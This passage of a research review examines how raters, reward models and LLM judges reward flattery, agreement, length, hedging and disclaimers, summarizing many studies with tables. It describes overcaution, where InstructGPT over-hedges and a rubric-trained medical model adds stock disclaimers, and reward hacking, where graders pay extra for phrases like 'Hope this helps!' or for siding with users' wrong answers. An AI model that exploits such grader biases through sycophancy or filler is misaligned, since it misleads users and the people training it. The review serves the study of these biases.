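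Length had by far the largest weight, 0.249, compared with 0.019 to 0.031 for lists, headers and bold type. With style held equal, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. These results seem to conflict with HUMAINE, where longer answers win slightly less often. The voters, models and dates all differ, and HUMAINE's participants hold longer conversations, so people's preference for length is not fixed.

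In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emojis and tone. A Gemini model sorted each chatbot's side of a conversation into one of five tones, from very negative to very positive. The example of a very positive answer begins "A very specific and delightful question!", so this category includes at least some answers with flattering openers.

Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and positive ones 55% of the time. These win rates are not adjusted for which model wrote the answer. In the invented example from the previous section, raters who didn't care about openers still produced a win rate of 62%, so an unadjusted 64% is weak evidence that people prefer enthusiasm.

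The regression adjusts for model strength. Its weight for a very positive tone is 0.042 when emojis are the only other style feature and 0.029 when length and formatting are also included, so about a third of the apparent effect is associated with length and formatting. The smaller weight is about an eighth of the weight for length (0.238). Neutral answers have a negative weight in both versions, and the weight for emojis is close to zero.

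Both answers in a comparison respond to the same prompt, so an easy or pleasant topic can't favor one of them. But the effect of tone can depend on the request. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Arena attributes to users who asked the chatbot to roast them. An average over all prompts could likewise hide a dislike of "delightful question!" among people debugging code.

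The analysis also can't separate an answer's tone from its quality. A model may write more cheerfully on questions it can answer well than on those it can't. LMSYS warned of a similar problem with length, since working through a problem step by step makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right, and proposed randomized trials to address it.

### What winning answers have in common

For *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) counted affirmative openings, such as "Sure, here are five countries", in 49,865 Arena comparisons. These openings appeared in 7.30% of winning answers and 6.45% of losing ones, so when only one answer in a pair had one, that answer must have won at least 53% of the time.

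Winning answers had more of almost every feature counted, however. They were 20% longer on average and contained more lists and bold type, and 18.5% of them had exclamation marks, compared with 15.8% of losing answers. Zhang and colleagues did not adjust these counts for length or for the model that wrote the answer, so either could explain the gap.

Findeis and colleagues searched for compliments directly. For each pair of answers, a Gemini model judged which one showed a trait more, if either did, across 40 traits. The researchers then compared these judgments with the human votes. Their measure, which they call strength, works out to

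$$\text{strength} = \frac{W - L}{N}$$

where *W* is the number of comparisons won by the answer with more of the trait, *L* is the number it lost, and *N* is the number of all comparisons, including those where the trait was absent. Multiplied by 100, it gives the extra wins per 100 comparisons:

| The answer... | MultiPref | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| is more verbose | +34 | +16 | +26 |
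| is more polite | +14 | +1 | +15 |
| makes more confident statements | +6 | +10 | +10 |
| compliments the user's question or prompt | +6 | +2 | +1 |
| ends with a follow-up question | +2 | −3 | +4 |
| acknowledges limitations or uncertainty more | +1 | −5 | −1 |

In MultiPref, expert and non-expert annotators compared answers to prompts from earlier collections. PRISM consists of conversations about controversial and value-laden topics. Compliments scored positively in all three datasets, but the PRISM score was barely distinguishable from zero.

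A trait can have a low score even when people strongly prefer it, if it is rarely relevant. Offensiveness scored only +0.5 because it was relevant in just 70 of 10,000 Arena comparisons, though the more offensive answer won about 87% of those. The +2 for compliments could likewise reflect a weak preference across many pairs or a strong one in a few. If one pair in ten had a compliment, a score of +2 would mean that the answer with the compliment won 60% of those pairs.

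Compliments scored highest in MultiPref, where annotators were judging answers to other people's prompts, which counts slightly against the idea that praise works by flattering the person who asked. But verbosity also scored highest there, and a compliment makes an answer longer. Findeis and colleagues report each trait separately, so part of the +6 may be due to length. They note that their figures are correlations. They also checked the Gemini model's judgments against their own on ten traits, but compliments were not one of them.

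*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that preferred answers were slightly longer than rejected ones and expressed slightly more joy and love and marginally less anger. Length, sentiment and politeness had little influence individually.

### Agreement, and who is voting

The belief that people reward flattery comes largely from research on a different behavior, agreement with the user. In an early study, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used a regression to predict people's choices from features of the answers, and found that people were more likely to choose an answer if it matched the user's views. But agreement is often correct, and a regression that doesn't control for whether the user was right will count justified agreement as sycophancy.

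Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) made that distinction in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid, then score the answers from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). The margins below are the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

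| Comparisons | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| User makes a valid factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| User makes an invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common outcome in every dataset. In two of the three, the margin in favor of agreement was larger for valid factual claims than for invalid moral ones, as we would expect if people mostly like correct answers. Arena voters, by contrast, favored agreement most strongly on moral and interpersonal questions where the user was wrong.

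The datasets also differ in who voted. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection, crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. Arena's voters are members of the public who submit their own requests. Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to study diverse values. The results fit the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that people reward agreement more when they judge answers to their own prompts.

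These votes don't establish that the type of voter explains the differences in preference, because the types of voter also saw different answers and had different instructions. In Arena, the two answers in a pair usually came from different models, so the margin can partly reflect a difference in model quality. Petrova and colleagues also point out that Arena's voters are anonymous and self-selected, which makes them a poor sample of ordinary users.

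Voters don't divide neatly into paid annotators and ordinary users. HUMAINE's participants are paid, but they choose their own topics and talk to the models themselves, much as ordinary users would. Politeness scored +14 in MultiPref and only +1 on Arena, but that gap may not mean that hired annotators reward good manners more than the public does. Even among MultiPref's annotators, experts rewarded verbosity less than non-experts did (about +31 versus +37). Developers can shift paid raters' preferences further with written instructions, such as telling them to value caution. A preference for an opener in one dataset may therefore reflect the voters' task as much as their taste.

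## Experiments that add flattery to an answer and compare graders with people

Counterfactual pairs come closer to isolating flattery than ordinary votes do. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj and colleagues made answers more flattering, then asked people, LLM judges and reward models to choose between the two versions. LLM judges chose the flattering version about 75 to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. Reward models chose it about as often as people did.

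### One answer, rewritten twice

For the flattery test, the researchers generated 100 questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" GPT-4o answered each one and, as in the jargon test, rewrote its answer twice, first to make it more agreeable and then to remove the agreeable language. The second rewrite served as the plain version.

Four reward models with between 2 and 27 billion parameters scored the two versions. All four were trained on the same public collection of comparisons, published by the company Skywork. Three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also read both versions and picked the better one or declared a tie. Their prompt contained no rubric or warning about flattery. The researchers also recruited 300 people in the US and the UK through Prolific. Three people judged each pair and explained their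 choices, and nobody judged more than three pairs.

For pair *i*, let $m_i$ be 1 if the grader prefers the flattering version and 0 if not, and let $h_i$ record the majority of the three raters in the same way. The two measures are

$$\text{Skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i m_i, \qquad \text{Miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i |m_i - h_i|$$

Skew is the share of pairs in which the grader chose the flattering version, and miscalibration is the share in which it disagreed with people. The researchers applied the same measures to length, structure, jargon and vagueness, using 100 pairs for each. A grader can have a high skew and still usually agree with people. For example, reward models chose the more structured version in 89.5% of pairs, but people chose it about as often, and miscalibration was only about 15%.

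Both measures ignore how much higher one answer scores than the other, so neither is a premium. A reward model that scored the flattering answer 0.01 higher in every pair would have a skew of 100%.

### How far the judges and people differ

The gap between the judges and people is too large to be sampling error. With 100 pairs, a true rate of 50% would usually produce a result between 40% and 60%, and the judges' rates were 75% to 85%. The reward models' rate was slightly below people's, but sampling error could easily explain that difference.

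The 50% figure for people is less informative than it looks. Raters reached a majority on 85 of the 100 flattery pairs. The agreement rate in the paper's appendix implies that only about 22% of those majorities were unanimous, compared with the 25% expected from three people flipping coins. Raters were therefore either indifferent to the flattery or divided about it. The formula also counts a tie as a choice against flattery, so if the 50% covers all 100 pairs, people favored the flattering version in roughly 59% of the 85 pairs with a majority.

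When people are this divided, miscalibration says little about a grader. Suppose a grader chooses flattery at rate *s*, people choose it at rate *h*, and the two choices are unrelated. The expected miscalibration is

$$s(1-h) + h(1-s)$$

At *h* = 50%, this equals 50% for every value of *s*, so a grader that always chose flattery would get the same result as one that never did. Skew is therefore the more useful measure here. The reward models' miscalibration on flattery was 40.6%, so their choices matched people's only a little more often than chance.

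Bharadwaj and colleagues report that the five features they tested had a mean correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's choices. These are the paper's best-known averages, but they combine flattery with the other four features. On flattery alone, the reward models chose the altered version about as often as people did.

The opinionated questions also make it harder to separate the effect of praise in these rewrites from the effect of agreement. An answer that concedes that modern art is lazy differs in substance from one that disputes it, so the judges may have rewarded the agreement, the praise or both.

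### Vague answers and the training data

Reward models differed from people most clearly on vagueness. Like a stock phrase, a vague sentence could appear in many answers without being wrong. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested vagueness with 100 questions about research on language processing. GPT-4o rewrote each answer to touch briefly on many aspects of the topic, then rewrote it again to cover one aspect in depth at about the same length.

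The reward models chose the vague version about 61% of the time and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. The raters agreed with each other much more often here than on flattery, and about 57% of majorities were unanimous. However, because the questions required expertise, the raters were three of the paper's authors, who presumably knew what the experiment was testing. The paper's sample of a vague answer also lists its points under labels such as "Ongoing Challenges", so some of the reward models' preference may have been for structure.

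The researchers audited 2,500 training pairs. When only one answer in a pair had a list format, it was the chosen answer 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% for jargon. The reward models could have learned to favor both features from these imbalances.

The audit provides no such explanation for flattery or vagueness, because their correlations with people's choices were about the same in the training pairs as in the controlled test. This fits the reward models' moderate response to flattery but does not explain their preference for vague answers. The audit also can't explain the judges' preference for flattery, because the judges are commercial models that were not trained on this collection alone.

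### Agreement and confidence as separate tests

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models favor answers that agree with the user when the answers contain no praise. They added the user's guess to each question and left the candidate answers unchanged. The questions came from four benchmarks covering facts, reasoning and arithmetic. For each of five reward models, they kept only the questions on which the model had scored the right answer highest when the user made no guess. They then checked how often the model favored the answer the user had guessed.

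They tested confidence similarly, by adding "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to an answer and finding which label earned the most reward. A well-calibrated reward model should prefer a higher label on questions it gets right. The last column gives the correlation between the preferred label and correctness, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation.

| Reward model | Favored the user's wrong answer | Favored the user's right answer | Confidence correlation |
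|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% | 0.00 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% | 0.07 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% | 0.18 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% | 0.27 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% | 0.35 |

The middle column helps to interpret the first. The researchers had removed the questions each reward model got wrong, so every model would score 100% without a guess from the user. But DeBERTa, an older model, switched away from the right answer 40% of the time when the user named it. Much of its apparent deference may therefore be instability, with almost any change to the prompt altering its ranking. AllenAI-Llama-8B almost never switched away from a right answer that the user endorsed, but it switched to the user's wrong answer 58% of the time, which is much stronger evidence of a preference for agreement.

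Fein and colleagues also compared "The answer is..." with a version that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Let *C* be a correct answer, *I* an incorrect one and *U* the expression of uncertainty. They argue that a reward model capable of the task should rank them

$$r(C) \ge r(C+U) \ge r(I+U) \ge r(I)$$

All five reward models violated the last part of this ordering by preferring the plain wrong answer to the hedged one. When only the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Unlike the flattering rewrites, this test used fixed wording and left the answer unchanged, so it comes close to measuring the effect of a single phrase.

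A linear correction to the reward models' activations reduced the penalty for uncertainty. However, the same method could not reduce agreement with wrong answers without also reducing useful agreement or causing other problems. The researchers concluded that a simple direction in the activations captures hedging better than deference to the user.

### Searching for biases nobody listed

Both experiments tested features that the researchers had chosen in advance. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had a language model look for new ones by reading sampled answers with their reward scores and proposing features that seemed to raise the score. Other language models then added each feature to existing answers with as few changes as possible. The procedure kept the most promising features, generated variations on them and repeated the test.

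A feature was kept as a bias if its average premium was positive and an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, preferred the version with the feature less than half the time.

The procedure used the judge in place of people, so it doesn't classify flattery as a bias if the reward model and the judge both favor it. This could easily happen, since the three judges in the earlier experiment favored flattering answers far more than people did.

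The target was Skywork-V2-8B, the model that Fein and colleagues call Skywork-Llama-8B. Across 20 topics, the search produced 17 candidates for a final test on new prompts. Ten met the criteria for a bias, with statistically significant results for both the reward model and the judge. The strangest was a preference for three spaces between words on questions about politics. Four of the 17 candidates are close to stock phrases:

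| Added text | Topic | Premium | Judge preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends with "Hope this helps!" | Python debugging | +0.88 to +0.96 | 50% |
| Opens by claiming, "As an AI", to be objective and unbiased | Political opinions | +1.16 to +1.33 | 36–41% |
| Calls the user's vigilance responsible skepticism | Conspiracy theories | +0.24 to +1.05 | 9–36% |
| Suggests a mental health professional if the topic causes distress | Conspiracy theories | +2.46 to +3.20 | 17–26% |

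The ranges cover three rewriting models, and the premium can depend heavily on which one is used. For praise of the user's vigilance, the largest premium was more than four times the smallest. The rewriters had little freedom in how they added "Hope this helps!", and all three produced almost the same premium.

The result for praise of vigilance seems to contradict Bharadwaj and colleagues, because here the reward model scored the validation higher and the judge scored it lower. But the judge was a newer model, and the setting was very different. Validating belief in a conspiracy theory can do harm, while agreeing with an opinion about art is fairly harmless. How an LLM judge scores flattery therefore depends on what the answer flatters.

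Some of the answers the rewriters edited were bare refusals, such as "I can't help with that." Adding a sentence about mental health support to such an answer more than doubles its length and makes it less abrupt, so the large gain from that sentence may not carry over to a full answer.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained a language model to explain why a reward model had scored one answer above another. An explanation passed their test if adding the proposed feature to the lower-scored answer raised its score and removing the feature from the higher-scored answer lowered its score. If edits moved scores up or down at random, about a quarter of explanations would pass. For one reward model, 48% of explanations from the best explainer they trained passed, compared with 36% of GPT-4o's.

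The method also produced a list of 15 general tendencies of a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B, including preferences for direct answers with little unnecessary commentary, friendly and validating conversation, and endings that restate the main point. The list doesn't give the sizes of these effects, so readers can't use it to predict whether a friendly opener would raise or lower the score of a direct answer.

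In a narrower search for biases, the researchers used 50 pairs and kept an explanation only if it passed both edits and the reward model had disagreed with the recorded human preference. Using recorded preferences avoids substituting an LLM judge for people. The search found six biases in RM-Mistral-7B, including padding, assertive wording and precise statements of uncertainty that add credibility. None was a preference for praise, though the closest was a preference for answers that repeat the user's details or emotional framing.

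In one of the paper's examples, an edit changed more than intended. A reward model gave −4.16 to a weak answer about waves that ended by asking whether there are water waves on the moon. The edit was meant to add a question about which type of wave the user had in mind, but it also removed the question about the moon. The score rose to −1.69, and it is unclear from this pair how much of the gain came from removing the irrelevant question.

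### Adding only an opener or only a closer

Zhang and colleagues directly tested affirmative openers such as "Sure". They collected 200 answers that began with one, deleted the opener, and asked graders to compare each answer with and without it. A tie counts as half a win in the percentages.

| Grader | Type | Preferred the version with the opener |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | LLM judge | 88.75% |
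| Skywork-Critic | Model that writes its verdict | 85% |
| FsfairX | Reward model | 59.5% |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3-8B | Model that compares two answers | 47.75% |
| OffsetBias-RM | Reward model | 30.5% |
| ArmoRM | Reward model | 28.5% |
| Zephyr | Policy trained with DPO | 21% |

The two graders that express their judgments in words strongly favored the opener, while most of the others did not. Bharadwaj and colleagues found a similar split between judges and reward models on flattery. But all these pairs consist of an original answer and an edited one, and deleting the first words can leave an abrupt start. GPT-4 Turbo also preferred the original at least 75% of the time in each of the tests of bold type, lists, emojis, exclamation marks and links. Some of its 88.75% preference for the opener may therefore be a preference for unedited text.

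Two of these results match small differences in the graders' training data. FsfairX favored affirmative openers, which appeared in 5.58% of the chosen answers in its training data and 5.19% of the rejected ones. Zephyr strongly disfavored them, and in its training data they appeared in 10.94% of chosen answers and 11.73% of rejected ones. Two graders are too few to establish the cause, but the pattern fits the theory that a grader can learn a preference from a weak association in its data.

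Newer reward models also show little sign of favoring openers. When Wang and colleagues added affirmative openers to answers, Skywork-V2-8B scored them 0.48 lower on a broad mix of prompts and 0.86 lower on how-to questions. Because the openers were added to existing answers, any preference for unedited text would also lower these scores. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), another reward model scored "Rome" higher than "It is Rome" as an answer to a question about the capital of Italy, but that demonstration covers only one question.

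The closing phrase "Hope this helps!" had the opposite result. It raised Skywork-V2-8B's score by about 0.92 on average, while the LLM judge showed no preference, at exactly 50% for all three rewriters. This is the clearest measurement of a grader rewarding a stock phrase by itself. The increase is more than twice the 0.39 that the same reward model gave for bold type on the broad mix of prompts, and it is surprising because that model usually penalizes exclamation marks.

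A premium of 0.92 gives the version with the closer a 72% chance of winning under the Bradley–Terry model. The same premium would raise the share of answers with the closer from 2% to 11% at β = 0.5, and to more than 99% at β = 0.1, under the exponential formula from the theory section.

Wang and colleagues measured how much "Hope this helps!" raised the score only on questions about debugging Python code, and such an effect can change sign between topics. Triple spaces between words raised the score by 1.39 on political opinions but lowered it by 2.20 on Python debugging. In answers about medicine or history, "Hope this helps!" might likewise leave the score unchanged or lower it.

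A phrase also has to appear before training can reinforce it. Wang and colleagues sampled answers for the Python test from six open models, and none of the answers ended with "Hope this helps!" A policy that started from one of those models might almost never produce the phrase, and the extra reward for it would then have little effect. The researchers warn that a policy may never learn some of the biases they found.

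None of these experiments tested "Great question!" alone or asked people to choose between two answers that differed only in an opener or a closer. There is therefore no human rate to compare with the reward model's preference for "Hope this helps!" That preference could be an error or reflect a mild preference that people share.

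## Hedges and disclaimers: rewarded in some settings, penalized in others

Findings on hedges and disclaimers seem to conflict. OpenAI suspected that its raters rewarded hedging, and a model trained on medical rubrics learned to add far more disclaimers, but other studies found that graders give lower scores to answers that express doubt. Part of the conflict comes from grouping two kinds of sentence together. "I'm not sure, but I think it's Nouakchott" expresses doubt about a fact. "See a doctor if the numbness spreads" warns about a risk, and a writer can include it while certain of everything else in the answer. Much of the remaining conflict comes from differences in the instructions that graders receive.

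### Instructions to reward humility

Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT over-hedged on factual questions. In their example, when asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was "no way to accurately predict" the result. It listed factors such as the weight of the ball and what the pumpkin is made of, and mentioned only at the end that the pumpkin might be obliterated. The researchers thought the pumpkin would probably explode completely.

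OpenAI's researchers suspected that their own instructions were partly to blame for the hedging. They had told raters to reward "epistemic humility", meaning openness about the limits of one's knowledge. Raters may then have favored hedged answers in general, even to easy questions, and the reward model would have learned that preference. If so, the preference came from the developer at least as much as from the raters, since the researchers wrote the instructions and settled unclear cases in a shared chat room.

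This explanation is plausible but untested. Ouyang and colleagues did not count hedges or compare their raters with raters who had different instructions, and they picked the pumpkin question to illustrate the problem.

### Graders that penalize doubt

Graders that are not instructed to value humility tend to penalize it. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, gave a public reward model questions about capital cities, with replies based on 30 common phrasings. Plain replies scored 4.03 on average. Replies that expressed certainty, such as "I'm 100% certain it's...", scored 0.82, and replies that expressed doubt scored −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of almost six points means that a plain reply would beat a doubtful one more than 99% of the time. This reward model favored answers that made no comment on their own reliability over both confident and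 doubtful ones.

LLM judges ranked the three styles in the same order. For *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), researchers had GPT-4o add phrases of certainty or doubt to existing answers, and people then checked that the results read naturally. Each judge saw a question, a reference answer and one of the edited answers, and had to decide only whether the answer was correct. These are the results for 844 correct answers originally written by GPT-4:

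| Judge | Accepted the plain version | With certainty added | With doubt added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |

The judges could compare each answer with the reference, so the smaller model was plainly wrong to reject half of the doubtful versions. Doubt also made it reject more wrong answers, but only because it rejected more answers of every kind. In a further test, the researchers added doubt to a stronger model's answers and compared them with a weaker model's. More than 30% of the judges' preferences switched to the weaker model.

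In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested how reward models respond to confidence stated as a number. They took answers from a standard test set for reward models and made two copies of each, one ending with "Confidence:" and a random number from 7 to 10, the other with a number from 0 to 3. Reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher number, even when the answer was the worse one in its original pair. The effect was weaker when no prompt had asked for a confidence score, which is more common in ordinary chat.

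All three studies are from 2024 and used models that are now old. The penalty from LLM judges shrank as the judges got larger, so current judges may show little of it. Reward models still had the problem in 2026, when Fein and colleagues found that all five they tested scored a plain wrong answer above a hedged one.

### Making the reward for doubt depend on the answer

Ideally, doubt would cost an answer points when the answer is right and earn points when it is wrong. Leng and colleagues tried to approximate this by adjusting the reward during training:

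$$r = \hat r + w\,(\hat r - \bar r)\,(s - 0.5)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the reward model's score for the answer with the confidence statement removed, $\bar r$ is a running average of such scores, *s* is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and *w* sets the strength of the adjustment.

Suppose *w* is 2 and an answer scores one point above average. Complete confidence adds a point, and zero confidence subtracts one. For an answer one point below average, the signs reverse, so the model gets a higher reward for expressing low confidence.

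On a multiple-choice test of common sense, raising *w* from 0.5 to 2 cut the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy from 15.5 to 4.6 percentage points, while accuracy stayed at about 77%. The same setting failed on grade-school math problems that the model had to answer without showing its work. The model got only about 10% right, and the gap was still about 80 points. One likely reason is that the method uses the reward model's score as a stand-in for correctness, and a reward model may not be able to distinguish a right number from a wrong one.

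Leng and colleagues also retrained the reward model. They showed it the same answer with high and low confidence, and trained it to prefer high confidence on answers that people had chosen and low confidence on answers they had rejected. The retrained model did prefer low confidence on the rejected answers, and it was still about as good at telling chosen answers from rejected ones. The bias against doubt was therefore not necessary for judging quality.

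### How people react to doubt

Zhou and colleagues looked for the source of the penalty in the four datasets, one of them synthetic, used to train their reward model. Expressions of doubt appeared in 4.47% of chosen texts and 5.02% of rejected ones, so when only one text in a pair expressed doubt, it won at most about 47% of the time. A 47% win rate corresponds to a premium of about −0.12, far smaller than the reward model's gap of nearly six points. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the reward model was scoring short replies about capital cities and the datasets contain longer texts, but such a weak tendency in the data hardly explains such a large penalty.

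The raters may also have had good reason to reject doubtful answers. When Zhou and colleagues prompted nine language models to say how sure they were on exam questions, answers that expressed doubt were right 32% of the time, compared with 53% for answers that expressed certainty. If the preference data has a similar gap, raters who cared only about correctness would have chosen doubtful answers less often. Zhou and colleagues describe the raters' choices as a human bias against uncertainty, but their counts do not separate dislike of doubt from dislike of wrong answers.

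*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) offers better evidence that tone misleads people. The researchers instructed models to write either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way". Crowdworkers then marked which answers contained factual errors, and the researchers checked a sample themselves.

| Style | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
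|---|---|---|
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

Crowdworkers judged cautious answers wrong about three times as often as assertive ones. The researchers found the reverse, with errors in 24.6% of assertive answers and 12.5% of cautious ones, but they checked only about 50 to 60 answers per style, so that difference could be chance. Crowdworkers found errors in just 2.2% of assertive answers, which is too far below the researchers' 24.6% to be chance and shows that they missed most of the errors in those answers.

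The style instruction changed the content as well as the tone, so these were not counterfactual pairs. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims. Models also refused 24% of requests under the cautious instruction and 3.5% without it. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of the table's figures.

By contrast, participants in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* judged answers on correctness and showed no bias against expressions of uncertainty. The difference may be how hard the answers were to check. Comparing a short trivia answer with a reference is easier than verifying a product description or a how-to guide, and people may well rely on tone mainly when checking is difficult.

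More recent evidence suggests that people's dislike of doubt is mild. In the votes that Findeis and colleagues analyzed in 2025, acknowledging uncertainty counted slightly against an answer on Chatbot Arena and made almost no difference elsewhere. For *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people to rate 15 medical chatbot answers. A tentative tone had little effect on how participants saw the answers. This is weak evidence that tone doesn't matter, because participants generally thought the chatbot sounded confident even when its wording was tentative, and the answers differed in content as well as tone.

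A grader that penalizes expressions of doubt removes information readers can use to decide which answers to trust. Zhou and colleagues had people play a trivia game in which they could accept an AI's answer or choose to look it up later. When the AI expressed doubt only about wrong answers and certainty only about right ones, players made the right decision 97% of the time. In another version, the AI gave five confident wrong answers during the first 20 questions. Players' accuracy fell to 76% during those questions and recovered only to 86% afterward, even though the AI's wording was reliable again. People relied on plain answers about as often as confident ones, nearly 90% of the time, so a model that drops its hedges will seem confident even if it never says it is.

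### Rubrics that give points for disclaimers

Mahmoud and colleagues found that rubrics can reward disclaimers directly. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions, using GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger of their two training judges, to score each answer against a rubric. To see what the rubrics rewarded, they used a language model to sort 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts by what the judge had to check.

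| What the criteria check | Share of rubric weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and topics are present | 70.6% | 24.1% | 38.5% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A disclaimer is present | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Claims are correct, or unwanted content is absent | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

The first three rows make up about 90% of the weight, and an answer can satisfy them by including certain content. Disclaimers improved more than any other category. They carry only 8.4% of the weight but supplied about 22% of the total gain in rubric score, calculated by multiplying each category's weight by its improvement.

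One sample criterion is met if the answer advises the user to "consult a healthcare provider before taking any action". A single stock sentence satisfies that criterion for any medical question, whereas a criterion about blood plasma in pregnancy requires knowledge of the subject. Every criterion in the training data also had a positive weight, so a needless disclaimer didn't lower the score unless another criterion required brevity or ruled out the disclaimer.

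More precise rubric wording could change this incentive. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, note that a rubric works as a prompt for the judge, so its phrasing can affect the scores. A criterion that names specific symptoms, like the one in the neck-pain rubric, would rule out a generic disclaimer if the judge enforced it.

Mahmoud and colleagues then had three frontier models compare the trained model's answers with the original model's. With the rubric, the three preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the original model's on 78.4%. They also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. Training raised the completeness rating by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

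The safety rating fell slightly, from 5.76 to 5.61, even though the trained model met more than twice as many of the disclaimer criteria. The extra disclaimers did not make the answers seem safer overall, but new factual errors may have canceled out some benefit. The answers also nearly tripled in length, so we can't infer from the judges' preference for the original model how much they minded the disclaimers. Mahmoud and colleagues describe their evidence on rubric design as correlational, and they did not retrain the model without the disclaimer criteria.

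Both automatically generated rubrics and rubrics written by physicians reward disclaimers such as "see a doctor." In HealthBench, a medical benchmark with physician-written rubrics, disclaimers account for 18.6% of the weight, more than twice their share in the training rubrics. On HealthBench questions, training raised the share of disclaimer criteria met from 45% to 56%, but the safety rating rose only from 5.11 to 5.14.

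### What deployed models do

Two studies of medical answers seem to disagree about whether disclaimers have disappeared. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked models released from 2022 to 2025 the same 500 medical questions, three times each. The average share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

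These averages make the decline look smoother than it was. The 2022 figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Most of the 2024 figure comes from Gemini 1.5 Flash, which included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers. If the nine models from that year count equally, the other eight averaged about 1.3%. The decline within OpenAI's models is more convincing. Their rate fell from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5% for GPT-4, 14.7% for GPT-4 Turbo and zero for GPT-4.5.

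In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) sent 227 real patient questions to four models in July 2025. Of the 908 answers, 97% advised seeing a medical professional, at least if symptoms persisted or got worse.

The two studies counted different kinds of statements. Sharma and colleagues counted statements that the model was an AI or was not qualified to give medical advice, and excluded suggestions to consult a physician. Reis and colleagues counted those suggestions. Both studies tested Grok 3. Sharma and colleagues found no disclaimers in its answers to medical questions, while Reis and colleagues found that 89% of its answers told the user to see a professional, some of them urgently.

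The questions also differed, because Reis and colleagues kept only messages in which people with undiagnosed symptoms asked for advice. But that difference alone is unlikely to explain a gap between zero and 89%. Recent models mostly no longer include the disclaimer "I am not a doctor", but they still recommend seeing one.

OpenAI's guidance makes a similar distinction. The examples in its Model Spec favor telling users when to see a doctor over announcing that the model is not a licensed adviser. But the guidance can't explain the whole decline, because other companies' models show it too. Sharma and colleagues note that developers do not publish how these safety features work, so outsiders can't tell which changes reduced the disclaimers. The counts therefore don't show that reward models or raters had started to penalize disclaimers.

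Advice to see a doctor can be a stock phrase. A physician and a psychologist judged that 77 of the 227 questions were of low urgency and that online advice would be enough at first. Reis and colleagues' counts imply that at least 57% of the answers to those questions still told the user outright to see a professional. The true share may be somewhat lower, because GPT-4o did most of the rating and was less likely than the doctors to recognize conditional advice such as "see a doctor if it gets worse".

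Urgent warnings matched the actual risk much more closely. Of the 213 answers that told the user to get help urgently, only 15 answered low-urgency questions. Advice to go to the emergency department is therefore a much better indication of how urgent the symptoms are than a simple suggestion to see a doctor.

Other studies have found disclaimers that bear little relation to risk. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave a health disclaimer on all 25 text questions about low back pain but on none of the five questions that included images, although interpreting a medical image calls for at least as much caution as answering a general question about back pain. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* used ten invented cases and found almost no linear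 correlation between how often DeepSeek R1 included a disclaimer and how often its answers were potentially harmful.

### Does the conflict go away?

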